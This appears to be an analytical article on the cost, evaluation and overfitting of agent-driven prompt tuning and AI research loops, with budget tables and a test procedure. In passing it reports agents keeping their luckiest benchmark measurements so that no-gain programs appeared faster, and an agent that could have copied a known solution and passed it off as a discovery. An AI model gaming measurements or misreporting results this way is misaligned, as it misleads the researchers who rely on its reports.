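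Prompts with shorter, more ordinary wording may generalize better to unseen data. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) tuned prompts for classifying online comments as hate speech or not with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Tuning for accuracy alone cut the error rate to 8.7% on the tuning data, but the rate on test data was 14.1%, hardly better than the 14.5% of a handwritten question. When they also penalised unlikely wording, the resulting prompt was "Is this hate speech?", which had an error rate of 13.1% on the tuning data and 11.2% on the test data.

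The penalty comes from a family of mathematical limits on overfitting. In a simple form, with probability 1 − δ,

error on new items ≤ error on tuning items + √((−log P + log(m/δ)) / 2m)

where m is the number of tuning items and P is the probability that a language model would write exactly that prompt, fixed before seeing those items. A long or peculiar prompt has a tiny P, which makes the last term large. The reason is that there are vastly more long prompts than short ones, so a search among them is more likely to find one that fits the tuning items by accident.

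For a page-long labelling prompt and 80 sessions, this limit would be above 100% error, so it would guarantee nothing. The experiment also used one dataset and an older model. The accuracy-tuned prompt narrowed the definition of hate speech by requiring an intent to cause harm or marginalise, and a reviewer with the codebook might have refused that edit.

### A procedure for choosing and testing a prompt

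1. Fix the splits before the first run. The tutoring team could keep its 80 labelled sessions for development and have the coders label random samples of the other 579, perhaps 80 for validation and 160 for the final test. The agent reads errors only on the development set, and the test labels stay on a machine it can't reach.
2. Start from a prompt that contains the codebook's definitions, so that any gain is an improvement on what the researcher already had.
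3. Set the number of versions in advance and save all of them.
4. Score every version on the validation set without showing the agent those sessions or their scores. For each dimension, count the labels that the version fixed and broke compared with the first prompt.
5. Find the version with the highest validation score, then look for an earlier one that differs from it by no more than chance would explain. Choose the earliest such version, which will usually have fewer rules to check.
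6. Run the chosen version and the first prompt once on the test set. Report both scores on every dimension, with the numbers of labels fixed and broken. If the result is disappointing, don't try another version on the same sessions.
7. Keep the first prompt if the difference is within noise. If the new version fixes 9 follow-up labels and breaks 5, a split at least that uneven would occur 42% of the time between equally good prompts, and the extra rules haven't earned their place. If it fixes 14 and breaks 3, the figure is about 1%, and the team can adopt it.

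## What a run costs in money and researcher time

Chen and colleagues spent about $22 on the 21 versions of Experiment 1, and $7 to $8 per agent on the 11 versions of Experiment 2. These figures cover the fees for the language models. They leave out the human labels, the researcher's time and the work of building the loop. A fuller budget is

total = L + V × (C + A + R) + T + H

L is the cost of the human labels and V is the number of versions. For each version, C is the cost of the classifier's calls, A is the cost of the agent, and R is the cost of the researcher's review. T is the cost of validation on held-out data, and H is the cost of building the harness.

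### The bill for the tutoring study

In Experiment 1, model fees came to about $1.05 per version. The researcher spent about 5 hours on oversight, or 14 minutes per version. At an illustrative $40 an hour, that oversight cost about $200, roughly nine times the model fees.

The paper also reports a total of 5 hours for all three agents in Experiment 2. If the two experiments took 5 hours each, the review cost $400. If they shared those 5 hours, review time was less than 6 minutes per version, near the bottom of the reported range of 5 to 15 minutes.

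Cross-validation took another 113 versions, for which Chen and colleagues give no separate price. Their estimated cost is roughly $75 at Experiment 2's rate of about $0.67 per version, or nearly $120 at Experiment 1's rate. Reviewing each version for even 5 minutes would have added more than 9 hours, or about $380.

| Item | Quantity | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold labels | 80 sessions | About $650 | Illustrative, explained below |
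| Experiment 1, models | 21 versions | $22 | Reported |
| Experiment 1, oversight | 5 hours | $200 | Hours reported, wage assumed |
| Experiment 2, models | 33 versions | $22 | Reported |
| Experiments 3 and 4, models | 66 versions | $30 to $48 | Reported range of $5 to $8 per agent and classifier |
| Cross-validation, models | 113 versions | About $75 | Estimated from Experiment 2 |
| Codebook and harness | Not reported | Unknown | – |

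The gold labels are the largest missing item. If a coder earns $20 an hour and needs 5 minutes per session to choose all three labels, two coders would take a combined 13 hours to label 80 sessions, which would cost about $270. Chen and colleagues write that training typically takes 2 to 4 hours per coder. Three hours for each coder, with a researcher present throughout, would add $240. The coders seem to have disagreed on about 21 labels. Discussing each one with the researcher for 5 minutes would add $140. The total is about $650, or four times the model fees for all four experiments and the cross-validation.

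On these assumptions, each further session after training costs about $5 to label and discuss, so the 80 validation and 160 test sessions suggested earlier would add about $1,200. Without them, a team can't tell whether the loop worked, though it may be tempted to skip them because the rest of the loop is so cheap.

The classifier's fees depend on the length of the prompt, because the whole prompt is sent with every session. At an assumed $5 per million tokens, cutting 1,000 tokens saves 40 cents on a pass over 80 sessions. Codex was probably saving about this much when it shortened its prompt to save tokens and broke the output format.

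### Is the loop worth the money?

Improving the prompt with one agent costs $5 to $8 per coding scheme. Chen and colleagues write that researchers can label thousands of sessions for that price, but it excludes the labelling itself and any human work. The labelling would also be cheap. A whole version cost about $1.05, including the agent, so the classifier could label the other 579 tutoring sessions for less than $8.

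Labelling them by hand would take one coder about 48 hours and cost $965 at the same assumed wage. The loop, its oversight and the final labelling cost about $230 in total. Labelling everything by hand would also require two trained coders and a sample labelled by both, so most of the cost of the gold labels applies to both methods.

A researcher could also write the codebook's definitions into a prompt and use it without an agent loop, which would save the $222 that Experiment 1 cost in model fees and oversight. An agent's prompt should be compared with this option above all when deciding whether to run an agent. The codebook prompt scored 0.77, and the evidence from held-out data that an agent's prompt does better is weak.

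A comparison with a person editing the prompt would also be useful. The researcher could have spent the 5 hours of overseeing Claude Code reading errors and rewriting rules by hand. Chen and colleagues note that people typically try only three to five versions this way, compared with more than 20 in the loop, but they didn't test whether the extra versions led to a better prompt than a researcher would have written.

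Each version took 10 to 15 minutes to run, so 21 versions took roughly 4 to 5 hours, not counting review. A reviewer who checks every version before the next one starts must return to the task about every 15 minutes and may get little else done in between. It can be easier to wait until the agent has prepared several separate edits and review them together.

### Ten weeks of agents against ten months of people

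*Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (Min, Uzunalioglu and Trabelsi, 2026) describes a longer project in more detail. At Nokia Bell Labs, the researchers used coding agents to improve a search system for telecom support. When part of a phone network fails, an engineer files a ticket describing the incident, and the system searches for an earlier document that explains the same problem. The researchers had about 250,000 tickets and 293,000 fault analyses, and tested the system on 7,600 held-out queries. The main score, Recall@1, is the share of queries for which the first document returned is a correct one.

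The search system uses an encoder, a model that turns each document into a list of numbers so that documents about the same problem have similar lists. The agents could change how the documents were prepared, which pairs of documents the encoder learned from, and how it was trained. On their own, they mostly adjusted standard settings such as the learning rate. The researchers therefore either wrote the other decisions into the code as variables for a single agent to change, or assigned each part of the problem to a different group in a team of agents.

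| Agents | Model | Told about the best human techniques | Experiments | Best Recall@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Cursor Composer 2.5 | Yes | 17 | 0.343 |
| One | Claude Sonnet 5 | No | 9 | 0.338 |
| One | GPT-OSS 120B | No | 12 | 0.335 |
| One | GPT-OSS 120B | Yes | 13 | 0.324 |
| One | Cursor Composer 2.5 | No | 33 | 0.274 |
| Team | Cursor Composer 2.5 | No | 132 | 0.265 |
| Team | Claude Sonnet 5 | Yes | 18 | 0.240 |
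| Team | GPT-OSS 120B | No | 4 | 0.204 |

The best campaign reached 0.343 after 17 experiments, compared with 0.380 for the best human-designed system, 0.251 for an earlier human system that combined several encoders, and 0.200 for a single human-trained encoder. Min and colleagues describe the agents' result as 90% of the best human performance. The gap was larger on Recall@10, which covers the first ten documents, and an engineer who reads down the list would notice it. The agents' system scored 0.630, about 80% of the human system's 0.783.

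A campaign of 10 to 20 experiments cost an estimated $150 to $200 with Cursor and two to three times as much with Claude. GPT-OSS, a model whose weights anyone can download, had no usage fee because the team ran it on its own machines. The Cursor estimate excludes setting up the project, building the harness and adjusting the agents' instructions. It also excludes the GPUs, which the winning campaign used for up to a week.

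#### More experiments, lower scores

The longest campaign ran 132 experiments, which would cost about $1,000 or more at the rate for the shorter Cursor campaigns. It scored 0.265, well below the 0.343 that another campaign reached in 17 experiments. The two campaigns also differed in that one used a team and the other a single agent. Teams started from MiniLM, a smaller encoder than the MPNet that single agents started with, and agents rarely proposed replacing the encoder they were given.

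This also casts doubt on the paper's conclusion that using a team made no substantial difference. All three teams scored lower than all five single agents, which had a 1 in 56 probability of happening by chance. The smaller encoder may explain the whole gap, or the teams may have done worse regardless. Distinguishing the two would require running teams and single agents from the same encoder.

Comparing the two single-agent Cursor campaigns avoids this problem. The one with 33 experiments scored 0.274, and the one with 17 scored 0.343. The shorter campaign also had notes on the techniques in the best human system, but the agent didn't use them. The number of experiments is therefore a poor measure of what a team gets for its money, though two campaigns are too few to show that stopping early helps.

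The agents often changed settings without examining the data. One raised the maximum length of a document from 256 to 384 tokens without checking how long the documents were. A short script could have measured them in minutes, without any training. Another agent trained for two passes over the data instead of one, when a graph of the error during training would have shown whether more passes were likely to help. In a labelling project, the equivalent check is to count how many sessions contain a phrase before paying for a new version with a rule about it.

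No agent tried the main techniques in the best human system, such as having a second model re-rank the results, even when its instructions described them. The winning system did learn from pairs of tickets about the same problem, which the earlier human systems had not used. This was useful, but the researchers had helped by letting the agent vary the selection of training pairs.

#### How much time did the agents save?

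Min and colleagues completed the project in 10 weeks, compared with about 10 months for the human-built systems. They acknowledge that this isn't a controlled comparison. The agents began with a dataset, code, scoring program and baselines that people had already built, and two of the paper's three authors had worked on the human-built systems. The human team also produced a better system. A fairer comparison would use the time the human team took to pass 0.343, but the paper doesn't report it.

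The 10 weeks also required human work. Agents stopped early despite instructions to "never stop", so the team wrote a script that restarted them every time. Cursor repeated experiments it had already run, and Claude sometimes debugged the surrounding scripts instead of running experiments. GPT-OSS often explained how to start a team of agents without starting one. The paper doesn't report how many hours anyone worked, but as an illustration, one person working full time for 10 weeks at $40 an hour would cost $16,000, at least 80 times the fee for the winning campaign. This suggests that a team planning such a project should estimate staff time before it compares the prices of agents.

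### Why some experiments cost hundreds of dollars

The cost of a loop depends mostly on the cost of scoring one version. In the tutoring study, the classifier reads 80 short transcripts. In Amazon's book recommendation project, an experiment on System A used several GPUs for 9 to 19 hours, while one on System B used a single GPU for 6 to 52 minutes. Chandran and colleagues calculate that an experiment on System A cost about 760 times as much as one on System B.

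The paper doesn't give exact prices, but it puts an experiment at hundreds of dollars on System A and a few dollars or less on System B. If an experiment on System B cost $1, one on System A would have cost $760. At those prices, the 60 experiments on System A would have cost about $46,000 and the 150 on System B $150. About 18% of the System A experiments failed for technical reasons, which would have wasted around $8,000.

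This explains why only System A used a model to repair scripts before they ran. On System B, a program undid any change that failed. A labelling loop is much more like System B. Testing an edit costs about a dollar or less, while 5 to 15 minutes of review costs $3 to $10 at $40 an hour, so running the classifier before each review adds little to the cost, even if the reviewer rejects many of the edits.

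Evaluation also accounted for most of the cost of a run by SkyPilot, which makes an open-source tool for launching jobs on cloud machines. Claude Code worked on Karpathy's task for 8 hours with 16 GPUs and submitted about 910 experiments, of which about 700 gave valid results. SkyPilot estimates that Claude cost about $9 and the GPUs about $260 at assumed rental prices, though its documentation rounds the GPU figure to $300. The agent accounted for about 3% of the total. In another SkyPilot example, where agents speed up ordinary software, the agent also costs $9, but the machines cost only $20 because the tests don't need GPUs.

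The 16 GPUs made the search faster but not cheaper. They used 128 GPU-hours in total, almost 80% more than the roughly 72 hours SkyPilot estimates one GPU would have needed to reach the same result. The loop lowered the score from 1.003 to 0.974 bits per byte (lower is better), and about three quarters of that improvement came in the first 200 experiments. The last 210 experiments brought almost no improvement, so stopping before them would have saved about $60.

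### When does a person become cheaper?

METR (2026) proposes a way to compare agents and people on the same budget. Agents often make quick progress and then stall, while people are slower at first but keep improving. METR defines the agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the two perform equally well. The agent achieves more than a person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR compared the cost of progress by agents and people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Accounts from two experienced contributors implied about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500. METR then started six agents from a record set in March 2026 and measured their expenditure horizons, the amount of spending at which an agent's gain equals what a person would achieve for the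 same money. The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,000, and the agent at the top of that range had gained about 1.2% by that point.

Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most of these runs. METR thinks its harness was wasteful, because the agents had constant access to a large group of GPUs and used it freely. But a cheaper harness would not have changed the results much, since the agents stopped improving. The final programs from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were no faster than the original when METR tested them again. They had appeared to improve during the runs only because the agents kept the luckiest measurements.

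The human figure is very uncertain. The horizon is probably longer for current models, because the best agents in this test, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, have stronger successors. In Prime Intellect's runs on a related task, Claude Fable 5 closed about ten times as much of the gap to the human record as GPT-5.5 did.

The method could be useful for labelling prompts. A researcher would record the held-out κ after each hour of manual editing, and after each equivalent amount spent on an agent and its oversight. At $40 an hour, the oversight in Experiment 1 alone would cost as much as 5 hours of manual work. If most of the manual improvement comes in the first two hours, an agent can save little money.

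### Did Amazon save eight engineer-weeks?

Chandran and colleagues estimate that the agents saved about 8 engineer-weeks across the two systems. They added up the engineering time equivalent to the failed experiments on System A, the repeated tests of ideas that had already failed, and the time people would have needed to run more than 220 experiments by hand.

The first two items are waste that the agents produced, so it is hard to see why they count as savings. An engineer working by hand would also have had some failed runs, but the third item should already cover those. The failed runs alone could make up a large part of the total. If 18% of 60 experiments failed, that is about 11 runs of 9 to 19 hours each, or roughly 100 to 200 hours of machine time. That would be 2.5 to 5 weeks if counted as an engineer's working hours. The paper doesn't show how it converted machine time into working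 time, so the failed runs' true share could be smaller.

Machine time is also a poor measure of engineering time. An engineer can start a 15-hour job in the afternoon and do something else until it finishes. The estimate doesn't subtract the hours people spent building the three-agent system, replacing an earlier design that kept failing, rewriting the agents' instructions and checking results between runs.

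The agents may still have been worthwhile. Their best version of System A scored far higher than the one engineers had built in four weeks. Nobody knows how long people would have needed to match it, or whether they would have tried, so the improvement in the system is better evidence for the project than any saving in time. To claim that the agents also saved time, a team would need to log the hours its staff spend on them, starting on the first day.

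### What other budgets bought

No level of spending guarantees a result. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a system of agents that chooses an open research problem, writes a program to check solutions, and searches for better solutions. In its first fully autonomous run, the system looked for the largest set of 16-digit binary words that remain distinguishable after losing any two digits. The run took under two hours, cost $9.86, and tied the existing record of 223 words.

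Only $3.46 of the run's cost went on the search. Choosing and preparing the problem cost $3.99, checking cost $2.09, and the final report cost $0.32. The first check, which cost $1.32, showed that the system had set out to beat an outdated record of 215 words. Without that check, the agents could have copied a known solution and reported it as a discovery. Two more runs brought the total to $27.42, and both also ended in ties.

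Ganesan also gives a reason to set a spending limit on each run. One agent in an earlier project worked for 40 minutes and cost $7.15, which pushed a session with a $10 budget to $13.88. In another test, an agent did more experiments because it had notes from previous runs. Its cost doubled, while its score rose from 0.927 to 0.944, a difference within the noise.

Kirgis and colleagues gave two agents $3,000 each in credits, which didn't cover GPUs. One agent used only just over a third of its credits and the other about 40%, or roughly $1,000 to $1,200 per paper, although experts rejected both papers.

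*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more expensive failure. The research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method as good as one people had recently published, which teaches a model to learn from its own mistakes. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time on experiments, and the best achieved 15% of the published method's gain.

OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, more than 100 times the model fees for Experiment 1. That figure covers all of a researcher's work with AI, not a single run, and list prices differ from what it costs OpenAI to operate the models.

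The table shows what each amount covers. The amounts are not directly comparable, because some are mostly model fees and others are mostly GPU time.

| Work | Amount | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring prompt, 21 versions (Chen and colleagues) | $22 | Agent and classifier | Gold labels, 5 hours of oversight, harness |
| Telecom search, one Cursor campaign (Min and colleagues) | $150 to $200 | Agent fees for 10 to 20 experiments | GPUs, harness, staff |
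| Book recommendation, one System A experiment (Chandran and colleagues) | Hundreds of dollars | Rented GPU machines | Agent fees, engineers |
| Karpathy's task, 910 experiments (SkyPilot) | About $270 | $9 for the agent and the rest for GPUs | Staff, setup |
| NanoGPT speedrun (METR) | Over $10,000 | Agents and experiments | Staff |
| Autonomous mathematics run (Ganesan) | $9.86 | Model fees, including checks | Machines, building the system |
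| Open-ended research paper (Kirgis and colleagues) | $3,000 allowed, less than half spent | Model fees | GPUs, staff, expert reviewers |
| Inventing a training method (Owen and Bye) | Thousands of dollars | GPU time | Agent fees, staff |
| Median researcher at OpenAI | $2,400 a day | All AI use, at list prices | Salary |

### Where to spend the next $200

For a labelling project like the tutoring study, another $200 would buy about 300 more versions at Experiment 2's rate, 5 more hours of review, or about 40 more gold-labelled sessions.

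The 300 versions are the worst choice. The agent would still be working on the same 80 sessions, and each extra version would add a chance of picking a prompt that fits them by luck. Five hours of review could be worthwhile if the agent's edits change many labels and the researcher has been approving those edits quickly. Otherwise, labeling more sessions is probably the best use of the money. Forty more would expand the test set from 80 to 120 and lower the standard error of κ from about 0.065 to 0.053. The new labels would also remain useful if the team later changed its agent, classifier or whole prompt.
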